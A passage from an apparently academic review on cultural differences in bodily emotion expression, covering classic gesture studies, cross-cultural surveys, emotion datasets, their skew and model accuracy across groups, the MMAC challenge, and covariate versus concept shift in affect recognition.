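David Efron's *Gesture and Environment* (1941) is the classic study of unposed movement. It was part of a Columbia University project led by the anthropologist Franz Boas, who wanted to know whether people inherit or learn their habits of movement. Efron and Foley's preliminary report, *Gestural Behavior and Social Setting*, describes how they filmed two groups of New Yorkers in everyday conversation. One group was Jewish, mainly of Lithuanian and Polish origin, and the other was Italian, mainly from Sicily and the area around Naples. Nobody in the films knew about the study. The researchers projected the film onto graph paper, marked the wrists and elbows in each frame and joined the marks, which produced a handmade version of skeleton data.

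Among people who had kept their group's language and customs, the Italians tended to move the whole arm from the shoulder, often using both arms at once in large, smooth, symmetrical sweeps to the sides. The Jewish speakers kept their upper arms close to the body and gestured from the elbow or wrist, usually with one hand at a time, in jerky zigzags towards the listener. They also touched their listeners more, and one took hold of a listener's arm and gestured with it. The Neapolitans had about 125 gestures with fixed meanings, much like those in a book published in Naples in 1832, while Efron and Foley saw only six such gestures among the Jewish speakers.

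These differences mostly disappeared among people who had assimilated into American society, which suggests that the gestures were learned. Being born in America was not enough to remove the differences. American-born students at Yeshiva College, a traditional Jewish school, gestured much like people in the immigrant neighbourhoods, but American-born Jews at an exclusive Fifth Avenue club did not. But the assimilated groups were mostly middle or upper class, and Efron and Foley observed many of them at resorts, clubs and Columbia itself, so class and setting could explain some of the change. Efron and Foley partly accept this, since they found that people had adopted the gestures of their own social class rather than those of Americans in general.

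The preliminary report is mostly descriptive and doesn't give the number of people in each group. It compares how people moved in conversation but doesn't record what they felt, so it can't show that angry Italians moved differently from angry Jews. But differences in ordinary conversation could cause errors in an affect model. Large arm movements are among the usual signs of anger and joy, so a model trained on reserved speakers might label an Italian's account of a train journey as strongly emotional. The same habits might let software predict a performer's background regardless of the emotion expressed.

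### Remembered gestures in Japan and the United States

In 1988 Klaus Scherer and colleagues published a survey in which Europeans, Americans and Japanese described times they had felt joy, sadness, fear or anger. According to Cheng and colleagues, the Japanese reported fewer hand, arm and whole-body gestures than the Americans. The samples were reasonably large, with 170 Americans and 171 Japanese, but the researchers did not observe the gestures themselves. The Japanese may have moved less, noticed their movements less or thought them less worth mentioning.

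The Japanese respondents may also have remembered milder emotions, since they rated their feelings as less intense. Matsumoto, Kudoh and colleagues (1988), in *Antecedents of and Reactions to Emotions in the United States and Japan*, found the same difference with a more detailed questionnaire. They asked 81 students in California and 193 in Japan to recall seven emotions, and the Americans said theirs had been stronger and had lasted longer. If people gesture more when they feel more, this difference in intensity alone could produce fewer gestures in Japan, even if Japanese and Americans move in the same way when they feel an emotion equally strongly.

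Display rules are the more familiar explanation, but this survey gives them little support. The researchers expected the countries to differ in how much people reported trying to hide or control their feelings, but found no significant difference. Display rules could still play a part, because someone who has followed a rule since childhood may not notice any effort.

Scherer and Harald Wallbott extended this research to 37 countries. In *Evidence for universality and cultural variation of differential emotion response patterning* (1994), they report that the differences between emotions were large and stable across cultures, but that cultures also differed in important ways in how people regulate and share emotions. According to the summary in *Affective Robotics*, people everywhere tended to remember joy as very expressive and directed towards others, and sadness as a turning away from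 them. This agreement fits basic emotion theory, but people could also report similar behaviour because they share ideas about what sad people do.

### Expressions posed in five countries

The largest comparison of posed expressions that includes some of the body covers China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. In an early version of the study, Cordaro describes how 120 young adults each heard one-sentence stories about 22 emotions and showed how they would express each one. For shame, they had to imagine being caught doing something that disgraced them and their family. Coders recorded the facial muscles, head position and larger body movements at the peak of each expression.

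A movement counted as common to all five cultures if significantly more than a sixth of participants in each culture made it. A movement that met this threshold in only some cultures counted as a cultural variation. The study found a common pattern for each emotion and 104 sets of cultural variations.

Cordaro then measured how closely each person's expression matched these patterns. The score is twice the number of movements that the person and the pattern share, divided by the person's number of movements plus the pattern's. The common pattern for sadness has three movements: a furrowed brow, drooping eyelids and a lowered head. Someone who makes five movements, including two of these, scores (2 × 2) / (5 + 3), or 0.5.

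Averaged over the 22 emotions, the score was 0.49 for the common pattern and 0.27 for the person's own cultural variations. The two patterns combined scored 0.58 on average, well below the sum of 0.76, so the separate scores can't be read as the shares of an expression that are universal and cultural. Cordaro also scored the patterns on the same people from whom they were derived, so the patterns would probably fit new people less well.

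| Emotion | Match with common pattern | Match with cultural variations |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Triumph | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Fear | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Sadness | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Shame | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Anger | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Interest | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The published version, *Universals and cultural variations in 22 emotional expressions across five cultures* (Cordaro, Sun and colleagues, 2018), describes a "gradient of universality" across emotions. Part of this gradient comes from the scoring. The common pattern for interest is a single movement, a nod, so somebody who nods and makes three other movements can score only 2/5. The pattern for amusement has seven movements, so a high score is much easier to reach.

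The number of cultural variations is also uncertain, because there were only about 24 people per country. In a group that size, about eight people had to make a movement for it to pass the test. If eight Koreans but only seven Indians made it, the movement would count as a cultural variation, although the difference could easily be due to chance. For a common movement, two groups of 24 would need to differ by nearly 30 percentage points to make chance an unlikely explanation.

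Most of the common patterns would be hard to detect in skeleton data. Apart from changes in breathing, the only two that involve the arms or trunk are a raised fist for triumph and a backward movement for fear. Several of the cultural variations would be easier to detect. Indian and Japanese participants covered their faces with a hand when sad, and Indian and Korean participants put a hand to the chest in relief. A model that uses only body data might therefore register larger differences between the five cultures than one that also uses the face.

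The results for pride suggest that the method can affect which movements people make. In Cordaro's study, an expanded chest passed the test in Japan and the United States but not in the other three countries, whereas the Olympic athletes Tracy and Matsumoto studied expanded their chests after winning wherever they came from. The athletes were standing and had just finished a fight. Cordaro's participants sat in front of a camera, and the instructions encouraged them to think of expressions for the face and voice. Chinese participants might well expand their chests after a real victory.

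Expressions of anger and sadness varied a lot, but mostly in the face, so the variation doesn't conflict with the Mayangna's success at recognising both emotions from posture.

### Posture during recalled emotions

Researchers can ask people to remember an emotion without asking them to display it, which is a compromise between posed and spontaneous behaviour. In *Cultural values shape the expression of self-evaluative social emotions*, von Suchodoletz and Hepach (2021) used this method with 132 students at an international university. Each student walked towards a depth camera in a relaxed way, then did so again after recalling pride, shame, joy or disappointment. The camera tracked 20 points on the body, and the researchers measured how far the upper body rose or sank compared with the relaxed walks.

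| Recalled emotion | First group of 66 students | Second group of 66 students |
|---|---|---|
| Pride | +0.25 cm | +0.36 cm |
| Joy | +0.07 cm | +0.08 cm |
| Disappointment | −0.37 cm | −0.53 cm |
| Shame | −0.55 cm | −0.62 cm |

The order was the same in both groups, which is good evidence that recalling an emotion affects posture. But the effects were tiny. Pride and shame differed by less than a centimetre, and the standard deviations for each emotion ranged from about 0.6 to 1 cm, so a model could not reliably tell from this measurement alone whether a student was recalling pride or shame.

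The students also rated their own values on a questionnaire that distinguished individualism from collectivism and, within each, an emphasis on equality from an emphasis on hierarchy. Together, these ratings were related to how much posture changed with each emotion. The relationship was probably weak, because the full statistical model explained only 7% of the variation in posture. Models without the cultural ratings explained 5% in the first group and 8% in the second.

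Everyone walked towards the same kind of camera in the same setting, so differences between recording sites could not be mistaken for cultural differences, as they could be in databases recorded in two countries. However, the study compared students with different values rather than people living in different cultures. Students who choose to study abroad may be unlike their compatriots, and they may pick up one another's habits on campus. Students who value hierarchy may also differ from others in personality or confidence, either of which could affect posture. The results therefore cannot show that people in a hierarchical country lower their bodies more when ashamed.

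### Emotions expressed through other channels

People in different cultures might also differ in how much they use their bodies to express emotion. Manokara, Đurić and colleagues (2021), in *Do People Agree on How Positive Emotions Are Expressed?*, asked people in 11 countries how others in their country express four positive emotions. Participants could choose any combination of face, voice, body, words and touch. The table covers 1,826 people in ten of the countries and excludes the United States, which the researchers surveyed separately.

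| Emotion | Most chosen channel | Chose body | Lowest country for body | Highest country for body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling moved | Face (86%) | 44% | China (35%) | Canada (56%) |
| Gratitude | Words (89%) | 42% | Netherlands (29%) | China (55%) |
| Interest | Words (80%) | 37% | Germany (30%) | Canada (46%) |
| Triumph | Body (84%) | 84% | China (75%) | Germany (93%) |

Participants in different countries broadly agreed on which channels suit which emotion. The clearest exception for the body was gratitude. Chinese participants chose the body for gratitude almost twice as often as Dutch participants did, even though they chose fewer channels overall. If these beliefs are accurate, a model that uses only movement would miss more expressions of gratitude in the Netherlands than in China. DIEM-A would not reveal this problem, because its performers had to express gratitude with their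 bodies whether or not they normally would.

The exact percentages are less trustworthy than the broad pattern. In one American sample, 69% said that people express triumph with the body, and in another, 90% did. That gap is wider than the range across the other ten countries. The first sample had read definitions of the emotions and the second had not, which may explain some of it. The samples also differed greatly between countries. The Dutch participants were mostly female students and averaged 20 years old, while the Indians averaged 42 and were recruited through social media. Most importantly, Manokara and colleagues measured beliefs about other people, and they say further research must establish whether people actually behave this way.

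Observers from different cultures can also differ in which channels they rely on. In *I Feel Your Voice* (2010), Akihiro Tanaka and colleagues presented Japanese and Dutch participants with a face and a voice that sometimes expressed different emotions, and asked them to judge one and ignore the other. Compared with Dutch participants, Japanese participants were influenced more by the voice when judging the face, and less by the face when judging the voice. The experiment did not test the body or measure how Japanese and Dutch people express emotion. But it suggests that two groups could label a recording with sound differently even if they would agree about the silent version, which matters for any model that combines channels.

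### Differences between countries, people and situations

Average differences between countries can be real and still be of little use for predicting how any one person will respond. Matsumoto, Nezlek and Koopman (2007) reanalysed Scherer and Wallbott's survey in *Evidence for universality in phenomenological emotion response system coherence* and found that the vast majority of the variation in people's self-reported ratings was between individuals in the same country. Barrett and colleagues likewise conclude that facial expressions of the same emotion vary substantially between cultures and situations, and between people in a single situation. Nobody seems to have measured how the variation in spontaneous body movement divides between countries, people and situations.

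To measure this, researchers would have to film many people in each country, and film each person several times. They could then calculate how much movement varies between countries, between people in a country, and between occasions for the same person. With only one recording per person, they couldn't tell a personal habit from the effect of that day's situation. The situations should also match across countries. If they film Japanese people with their bosses and Americans with their friends, the effect of company will look like a cultural difference. Researchers can also vary company deliberately, as in a related study co-written by Hepach, which measured the posture of 80 adults who recalled emotions either alone or in pairs.

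Researchers also need recordings of each person in a neutral state. Suppose Italians' hands travel 60 cm in a typical calm gesture and 80 cm in an angry one, while another group's hands travel 30 cm and 50 cm. Anger adds 20 cm in both groups, so the groups differ in how they normally gesture but not in how anger changes their gestures. A model that judged anger by raw distance would rate calm Italians as angrier than angry members of the other group. Subtracting each person's neutral distance would correct this error. If anger added 20 cm in only one group, however, the difference would remain after subtraction, and the model would need to learn a different sign of anger for the other group.

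Even this comparison could be misleading if one group felt the emotion more strongly, as the Americans said they did in the surveys. Researchers should therefore ask people to rate how strongly they felt each emotion, and compare movements at similar intensities. But people in different countries may use the rating scale differently. Adding a bodily measure such as heart rate would help, although heart rate also responds to physical effort.

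Detecting small differences between countries would require large samples. If individuals vary as much as the students in the depth-camera study, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 cm, researchers would need roughly 250 people per country to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2 cm difference between the countries' averages. Recording the same few performers more times would not adequately replace a larger sample, because it would mostly measure those performers' habits more precisely.

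Comparing how the same person moves in two cultures they belong to could help researchers separate culture from personal habit. Efron and Foley describe an Italian who gestured like a traditional Italian when speaking Italian to Italians, but in an assimilated way when speaking English to Americans. A model that adjusted its interpretation only for his nationality would predict the wrong gestures in one of those conversations.

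## Are the datasets skewed, and are the models worse for some cultures?

A dataset is skewed when some people, labels or situations are much more common in it than in the places where people will use the model. Skew doesn't always make a model worse for people who are underrepresented in the data. If basic emotion theory is right, for example, a model trained on Poles might work quite well in Kenya. Researchers therefore have to check separately what the datasets contain and how well the models work for each group. So far they have much better evidence about the contents.

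### Who appears in the movement datasets

Cheng and colleagues built DIEM-A partly because most earlier databases relied on actors from Europe and the United States. Several of the alternatives are small. *The MPI Emotional Body Expressions Database for Narrative Scenarios* (Volkova, de la Rosa et al., 2014) describes over 1,400 recordings of amateur actors telling stories. *Understanding Emotional Body Expressions via Large Language Models* (Lu, Chen et al., 2024) uses three other datasets: Emilya, the Chinese dataset KDAE from 2020, and EGBM, which has Polish actors. *MVRS* (Mousavi and Ilanloo, 2025) describes recordings of people watching virtual-reality videos instead of acting.

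| Dataset | People | Country | What they did | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMEP | 10 actors | Switzerland | Acted the same three scenarios for each emotion | Emotion the actor had to show |
| MPI | Amateur actors (eight in a related study) | Germany | Told stories, seated | Emotion the actor meant to show |
| Emilya | 11 actors | France | Showed eight emotions during seven everyday actions | Emotion the actor had to show |
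| KDAE | 22 semi-professional actors | China | Acted five easily recognisable scenarios per emotion | Emotion the actor had to show |
| EGBM | 16 professional actors | Poland | Acted seven emotions | Emotion the actor had to show |
| MVRS | 13 people aged 12 to 60 | Iran (the researchers' base) | Watched videos in a headset | Emotion the video was meant to cause |
| DIEM-A | 97 professional actors | Japan and Taiwan | Acted scenarios they had made up | Emotion the actor had to show |

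DIEM-A has more performers than the other six datasets combined, and most performers across all seven are East Asian. The old complaint that datasets rely on Western actors therefore no longer describes the whole field. But none of the seven comes from Africa, South Asia or the Americas.

Counting people can also be misleading, because models learn from clips. Emilya's 11 actors made 8,206 clips, and KDAE's 22 actors made 1,402. If the two datasets were simply pooled, Emilya's actors would have nearly six times as much influence on training as KDAE's.

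Accuracy on different datasets is a poor guide to how well a model works for different cultures. Lu and colleagues' system correctly identified the emotion in 86.4% of Emilya clips but only 63.4% of KDAE clips, which show Chinese performers. These datasets differ in more than culture. Emilya has about 750 clips per actor, compared with 64 in KDAE, and its seven fixed actions make it easier to learn how an emotion changes a movement such as walking. The two datasets also have different lists of emotions.

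### How skew gets into a dataset

Dataset makers choose whom to record, who assigns the labels, which emotion words to offer and which situations people act out. Each choice can make the data fit some cultures better than others.

The choice of people in a training set matters most when the same movement has different meanings across cultures. Suppose a training set contains 95 clips of a lowered head from a country where it means shame, and 5 from a country where it means gratitude. A model that can't tell the countries apart will be most accurate if it labels every clip "shame", which is right for 95% of the clips overall but wrong for every clip from the second country.

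A dataset can also represent people poorly because they express emotions less strongly than its performers did. In the MMAC challenge, Suzuki and colleagues' final system scored 38.3% macro-F1 on high-intensity clips and 30.8% on low-intensity ones. If display rules lead people in one country to show their emotions more mildly, a model like this will probably do worse for them, even if every movement has the same meaning in that country.

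Labels can reflect the assumptions of the people who assign them. *Beyond Universality* (Singh, Dandapat and colleagues, 2026) presents GCC-FER, a collection of facial videos put together at Indian institutions. Four trained annotators labelled its clips of African and South Asian people. Their agreement was about 0.70 for South Asian faces and 0.64 for African faces, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators may have known South Asian expressions better, or the African clips may have been less clear.

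The team then threw out clips that the annotators disagreed on. This common practice makes the remaining labels more consistent, but it also removes ambiguous expressions, which may be the ones that people from different cultures interpret differently.

Intended labels avoid the biases of outside observers but still depend on which emotions are listed. Emilya, a French dataset, has separate labels for panic, fear and anxiety, while KDAE, a Chinese one, has only fear. To combine them, an engineer has to merge Emilya's three categories or guess which one each KDAE fear performance resembles. DIEM-A's list includes seven emotions that Ekman and Friesen considered basic, plus five social ones. Cheng and colleagues gave DIEM-A's performers definitions in Japanese or Chinese, which reduces mistranslation, but the performers could not add emotions to the list.

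The situations affect how often each emotion appears as well as how it looks. *Emotion categorization of body expressions in narrative scenarios*, the related study with eight actors, has 237 recordings of joy from storytelling and 33 of shame. A model trained only on the stories would have about seven times as many examples of joy as of shame. In short scenes designed by the researchers, the same actors recorded the two emotions equally often.

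Fixed scenarios like GEMEP's make performers easier to compare, but a scene that evokes pride in Geneva may evoke embarrassment elsewhere. DIEM-A's performers chose situations that made sense to them, which brings in more cultural knowledge. However, a difference between Japanese and Taiwanese performances of joy could then come from the situations chosen rather than from how the performers express joy.

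### Unequal data and unequal accuracy for faces

Researchers have measured skew more thoroughly in facial datasets. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor, 2025) examined four widely used photo collections: AffectNet, ExpW, Fer2013 and RAF-DB. Software that estimates race classified 59.1% of the pooled faces as White, 13.5% as Asian, 8.3% as Black and 1.9% as Indian. With this mix, a model could misclassify the emotion on every face labelled Indian and lose less than two percentage points of overall accuracy.

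The emotion labels were also unevenly distributed. In the pooled figures, about 15% of the faces classified as Asian were labelled "sad", compared with 9.5% of those classified as White. About 11% of men and 4% of women were labelled "angry". A model could learn to predict sadness more often for Asian faces, although the difference may only reflect which photographs people collected.

These racial categories are not cultures, and the software may classify some groups less accurately than others. Hosseini and colleagues argue that using the same software throughout affects all groups equally. This does make the four datasets easier to compare, but error rates could still differ between Indian and White faces, so the 1.9% figure is approximate.

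Hosseini and colleagues also compared seven models on fairness measures, including whether a model detects true cases of an emotion equally often in each group. ResNet and XceptionNet, two older kinds of image network, were the least biased overall. ViT and CLIP, which use the newer transformer design, were the most biased, though often at least as accurate. For each measure, the researchers counted only the emotion with the largest gap between groups. That will often be a rare emotion, because a few mistakes in a small group can produce a large gap, so the ranking of models is more informative than the size of any one score.

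A simulation shows how easily a difference between datasets can look like a cultural one. In *Modeling Cultural Bias in Facial Expression Recognition with Adaptive Agents*, Freire-Obregón, Santana and colleagues (2025) gave each of ten simulated agents the photographs of one person. The agents learned mainly from their own photographs and then classified their neighbours' expressions. By the end of training, macro-F1 was about 0.70 for agents with Western faces and 0.58 for agents with Japanese faces.

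Each group had learned from faces in its own dataset, so this gap can't come from applying a Western model to Japanese faces. The Western photographs came from 70 stage actors and the Japanese ones from only ten women. Freire-Obregón and colleagues warn that the datasets also differed in resolution, lighting and how the photographers elicited expressions. The result shows that one dataset was harder than the other under these conditions, but the reason may have little to do with culture.

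### GCC-FER and culture-aware adaptation

GCC-FER is a more direct attempt to build a facial model that works for several groups. It has 23,934 five-second clips: 29% African, 28% South Asian, 24% Caucasian and 19% East Asian. Two annotators and a computer program judged each person's apparent ethnicity, and Singh and colleagues kept a clip if at least two of the three agreed. "Culture" in this dataset means appearance, so a Black Londoner and a farmer in Mali would both count as African.

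Singh and colleagues began with a network that turns each video into 768 numbers, called features, and predicts one of seven expressions from them. They then used software to measure 20 facial muscle movements and calculated each group's average. From these averages, the adapted model derives a multiplier and an offset for every feature:

adapted feature = group multiplier × original feature + group offset

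For example, if a feature tracked how widely the mouth opens, the model could give it more weight for a group whose members usually open their mouths less. Training adjusts the multipliers and offsets along with the rest of the network.

The table shows the average share of clips that each version recognised, counting all seven expressions equally.

| Version | Average recall |
|---|---|
| No group information | 54.2% |
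| Multipliers and offsets with random starting values | 57.0% |
| Group label added as an input | 59.0% |
| Separate final stage for each group | 59.4% |
| Multipliers and offsets based on muscle movements | 61.7% |

The full method gained 7.5 points over the version with no group information. But just giving the network the person's group gained 4.8 points, so most of the benefit didn't require knowledge of facial muscles.

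It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit has to do with culture, because the groups' clips came from different sources. The African and South Asian clips came from YouTube, and the Caucasian and East Asian clips from an older dataset called DFEW. By the paper's counts, 32% of the YouTube clips have neutral expressions, compared with 16% of the DFEW clips. For fear, the shares are 4% and 10%. Since a person's group indicates which source the video came from, a model given the group might simply adjust its guesses to how common each emotion is in that source, without learning anything about how Africans or East Asians express fear.

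In a second experiment, on DFEW alone, Singh and colleagues gave every clip the same multipliers and offsets, based on the average of all groups. Recall rose from 53.1% to 58.9%, although the model had no information about anyone's group. In principle, this change gives the network no new ability, because the next stage computes weighted sums of the features and could have learned the same adjustment through its own weights. The gain of nearly six points probably came from some effect on training, such as better starting values. Group-specific values raised recall by another five points, to 63.9%, but a similar effect could account for part of that increase.

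Singh and colleagues trained a separate model for each group and reported average recall of 63.1% for Caucasian faces, 60.6% for East Asian, 60.4% for African and 58.3% for South Asian. These scores show how difficult each group's data was for a model built for it. They don't show how well a single model shared across the four groups would perform on each, which a developer would need to know before releasing one.

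### Language models and generated gestures

Language models that also accept images or movement have learned from much more than small emotion datasets, but their explanations of emotion may still depend on a narrow source. Lu and colleagues converted skeleton data into a form that a language model could process, and trained the model to name an emotion and give reasons for its answer. To teach it to give reasons, they wrote descriptions for 279 clips with the help of one published survey of emotional gestures. The model's explanations may therefore reflect that survey's account of an emotion such as shame, regardless of who is moving.

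In one prompt, they also told the model which emotion the person was showing and asked it to explain why. A model can produce a convincing explanation even if the label is wrong, so fluent explanations are weak evidence that it can interpret local expressions.

In a preliminary test, Nishida and Ishiguro showed pictures of DIEM-A skeletons to a recent vision-language model that they hadn't trained for the task. The model ranked the correct emotion last out of twelve. The test didn't compare countries, but it suggests that general knowledge of images doesn't automatically transfer to bodies shown without faces or surroundings. A cross-cultural test of such models should include full videos as well as skeletons. Otherwise, researchers could attribute errors to cultural differences when the model is struggling with skeleton pictures.

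There is some evidence that models that generate movement perform unevenly across cultures. *SICAGE* (2026) describes software that produces gestures for Indian, Italian, Japanese and Turkish speakers. A version with learned representations of each culture had the best ratings for Indian gestures and was best or tied for Japanese ones. For Turkish gestures, another version had the highest average on most questions, though the difference could be due to chance. The raters may not have known all four styles equally well, which could have affected the ratings. The results also concern generating gestures that accompany speech, rather than recognising emotions.

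### The MMAC challenge

The clearest recent results on emotional movement come from the MMAC contest in September 2026. Its organisers called it "Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition from Body Movements" and argued that current models neglect social emotions, context and culture. Teams received 7,992 clips from DIEM-A, showing 40 Japanese and 34 Taiwanese performers, and had to label another 1,944 clips of nine new performers from each country. Every performer acted each emotion equally often.

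The table gives macro-F1 from leave-performer-out tests. The baseline used 92 performers, but Suzuki and colleagues used only the 74 with public labels, as did Nishida and Ishiguro, so small differences in score mean little.

| System | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Arzate Cruz and colleagues' small network | 24.0% |
| Organisers' baseline | 25.2% |
| Suzuki and colleagues' average of three models | 35.3% |
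| Nishida and Ishiguro's average of eleven models | 36.8% |

Arzate Cruz and colleagues aimed for speed. Their network scored within about a point of the baseline with a fifth as many adjustable parameters, and took 1.1 milliseconds per clip instead of 13.9.

Nishida and Ishiguro's entry, which won the Best Performance Award, did about as well on the hidden test (37.23%). It averages the scores that eleven models give each emotion and picks the emotion with the highest average. This works because the models tend to fail on different clips, so averaging can often correct one model's mistake. The best single model scored 30.1%, nearly seven points less than all eleven together.

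Four of the eleven models used components trained on other data, mostly recordings of general movement. Removing these four models lowered scores by 3.1 points for Japanese performers and 2.8 for Taiwanese performers, so the outside data seems to have helped both groups about equally. Recordings of general movement don't need emotion labels, which could make it easier to cover more cultures. But these results don't show that the same data would help in a third country.

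The teams also tested which parts of the body their models used, and got different answers. Arzate Cruz and colleagues trained separate networks on parts of the skeleton. The upper body alone scored 21.7%, compared with 23.7% for the whole body and 15.3% for the torso alone. Yet small changes to the torso affected the baseline network's scores more than changes to any other region. Perhaps the network used the torso mainly as a reference point for the limbs. In Suzuki and colleagues' tests, removing the arms reduced performance the most.

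Nishida and Ishiguro compared the regions that mattered most to one of their models with Laban Movement Analysis, a system for describing movement. The two rankings agreed moderately, with a correlation of 0.50. For sadness, the model relied on regions involved in bowing the head and leaning the trunk. These analyses combine the Japanese and Taiwanese data, so they can't show whether a model relies on the head for Japanese sadness but the arms for Taiwanese sadness. Arzate Cruz and colleagues suggest culture-specific analysis as future work.

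### The gap between Japanese and Taiwanese performers

Two of the teams reported separate macro-F1 scores for each country. These scores come from leave-performer-out tests on the training performers, not from the hidden test.

| Model | Japanese performers | Taiwanese performers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki and colleagues, joint rotations | 25.6% | 27.0% | 1.4 points |
| Suzuki and colleagues, positions and speeds | 31.8% | 32.9% | 1.1 points |
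| Suzuki and colleagues, positions and speeds with softened labels | 31.9% | 32.1% | 0.2 points |
| Suzuki and colleagues, average of the three | 34.7% | 36.5% | 1.8 points |
| Nishida and Ishiguro, average of eleven | 35.3% | 38.9% | 3.6 points |

All five models did slightly better on Taiwanese performers, but they were tested on the same 74 people, so the five results are not independent. If the Taiwanese performers happened to express emotions unusually clearly, every model would score higher on them. The gap ranges from almost nothing to 3.6 points, depending on the model.

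Even the largest gap could easily be due to chance. Nishida and Ishiguro's score varied by about 4 points (one standard deviation) between test groups of seven or eight performers, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 11 points between individuals. With 40 people in one group and 34 in the other, the standard error of the gap is about 2.5 points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore roughly −1 to 9 points, which includes zero. This is only an estimate, but it fits their finding that scores for individual performers varied about fourfold.

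Even if the gap is real, it may not be cultural. The Taiwanese performers were younger on average, and 47% of them were women, compared with 56% in Japan. These figures cover all 97 performers, but the 74 used for training probably differed in similar ways. One group may also have chosen scenarios that are easier to act without objects or other people.

The recording rooms may have mattered more, since performers in Taiwan had about a third as much floor area as those in Japan. A performer showing fear can run away in the larger room but may have to back off or crouch in the smaller one. If a model recognises fear more easily from crouching than from running, the smaller room will raise the model's score on the Taiwanese recordings.

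Nishida and Ishiguro ruled out some technical explanations. The laboratory in Japan recorded its first five performers with different equipment, but those performers were not in the training data. They also recalculated the overall score without the seven earliest remaining Japanese performers. The score should have risen if poor early recordings had been lowering it, but it fell by 0.4 points. They conclude that the gap is not a finding about culture, and Suzuki and colleagues also avoid strong claims about culture.

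### Predicting the performer's country

Nishida and Ishiguro also found that a model could identify the performer's country about 69.8% of the time. Emotion accuracy was only 37.4%, so they call country "substantially more decodable than the target emotion". But the two tasks have different chance levels. There are two countries, and 40 of the 74 training performers were Japanese, so always answering "Japan" would be right 54% of the time. Chance for the twelve emotions is 8.3%.

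The correction for guessing used earlier for human observers makes the two figures easier to compare:

- **Country:** (69.8 − 54.1) / (100 − 54.1) = 34%
- **Emotion:** (37.4 − 8.3) / (100 − 8.3) = 32%

On this scale, the models did about equally well at both tasks. The comparison is rough because the inputs may have differed. Nishida and Ishiguro refer to the same skeleton features for both tasks in their ethics statement, but in their detailed results they link the 69.8% figure to 22 measurements from the marker recordings, called contact features. A stronger model given data from the whole skeleton might identify the country more often.

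The result is good evidence that the recordings from Japan and Taiwan differ, but not that the difference is cultural. If contact features describe how the feet meet the floor, they would be especially sensitive to room size, because people take fewer and shorter steps in a small space. Age can also affect how people walk. Hosseini and colleagues run a similar test on facial datasets by training a model to predict which dataset a photograph came from. They treat the model's success as a sign of hidden differences between the datasets, such as lighting, camera quality and head position.

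DIEM-A's neutral recordings, which the contest left out, could help explain the result. If a model identified the country equally well from neutral clips, it would probably be using the room, age or general habits of movement. If it did much better on emotional clips, cultural differences in expression would be a more plausible explanation, though the choice of scenario could also account for the improvement. Recording some of the same performers in both rooms would be a better test, because their age and upbringing would stay the same.

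A model that can predict a performer's country isn't necessarily worse at recognising emotion. Every performer in DIEM-A acted each emotion equally often, so knowing that someone is Japanese doesn't make shame or joy more likely. DIEM-A is better designed in this respect than GCC-FER, where some expressions are more common in some groups than in others. But a model could still learn to interpret the same movement differently in each country. That would help if the movement really has different meanings there, but hurt if the model is only responding to the size of the room.

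Adding the contact features to Nishida and Ishiguro's system lowered its macro-F1 by 0.6 points. They suggest the country signal made some performers look unlike the training data. That may be right, but such a small drop could have other causes.

### Nobody in the contest tested transfer

The contest's training and test performers came from the same two countries, so despite its title, it didn't test whether a model trained in one culture works in another. None of the three entries described here tested this either, although the teams had country labels for all the training clips.

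Suzuki and colleagues came closest to using culture. One of their models had an extra component that tried to predict the emotion from the country, scenario number and intensity during training. It scored 31.8%, compared with 31.7% for a similar model without that component or softened labels. This doesn't show that cultural information is useless because, as the paper describes it, the component received no movement data and so could not help the model learn to interpret movements differently in each country.

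A team could apply the balanced design from the dialect studies to the public data by training one model on 30 Japanese performers and another on 30 Taiwanese performers. Equal numbers would prevent the larger Japanese group from giving one model an advantage, and the team could repeat the test with different selections of performers.

If accuracy barely fell from one country to the other, any differences in culture, rooms and ages would have had little combined effect on the models, which would support sharing data between Japan and Taiwan. A large fall could come from any of those differences, so researchers would need recordings matched for room and age before attributing it to culture. Even if the fall were small, researchers could infer little about Brazil or Nigeria, because Cheng and colleagues chose Japan and Taiwan partly for their shared historical and cultural connections.

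## How to train a model when the same movement can mean different things

An affect model can fail in a new culture because people there make movements that were rare in its training data, or because familiar movements mean something else there. These problems need different training methods. Let x be a recorded movement and y an emotion label. P(x) is how often a movement occurs in a culture, and P(y|x), the probability of y given x, is how often that movement goes with each label. Two cultures differ by covariate shift if P(x) differs but P(y|x) is the same, and by concept shift if P(y|x) differs.

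Basic emotion theory predicts mainly covariate shift, where cultures differ in how often people make each movement but not in what the movement means. Dialect theory adds mild concept shifts, where some movements differ in meaning between cultures. Constructionists expect larger concept shifts, especially when the labels record the emotions that observers perceive.

However, a difference in P(y|x) doesn't prove that a movement has a different meaning. According to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), concept shifts are common in data tables, often because nobody recorded a relevant variable. Suppose people in one dataset bow mostly to someone who has helped them, and people in another bow mostly to a boss who has caught them in a mistake. The bow will have different labels in the two datasets, even if everyone would interpret each scene the same way. If the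 researchers also recorded whom each person was facing, most of the concept shift would disappear.

An emotion can also be more common in one culture than in another, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists separately as label shift. Suppose half of all ashamed people and half of all grateful people bow, wherever they live. Where the two emotions are equally common, 50% of bows express shame, but where gratitude is three times as common as shame, 25% do. An engineer can correct for this by adjusting the model's prior probability for each emotion, without retraining it on bows.

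Concept shift is also hard to measure when two groups move very differently. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that it has no clear definition for inputs that occur in only one group. If nobody in a culture makes a certain movement, we can't tell what it would mean there. They pair each example in one group with similar examples in the other, keeping the total distance small, and then compare the labels within pairs. They tested this method on enzymes and images, not emotions. For body movement, the result would depend on how engineers measure similarity. For example, a measure that ignored the hands might match a bow with joined hands to a bow with the arms hanging loose.

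### A worked example

Suppose people in two cultures, A and B, sometimes lower their heads and join their hands. In A, this movement expresses shame 70% of the time and gratitude 30% of the time. In B, the percentages are reversed. A model has to classify the movement as shame or gratitude.

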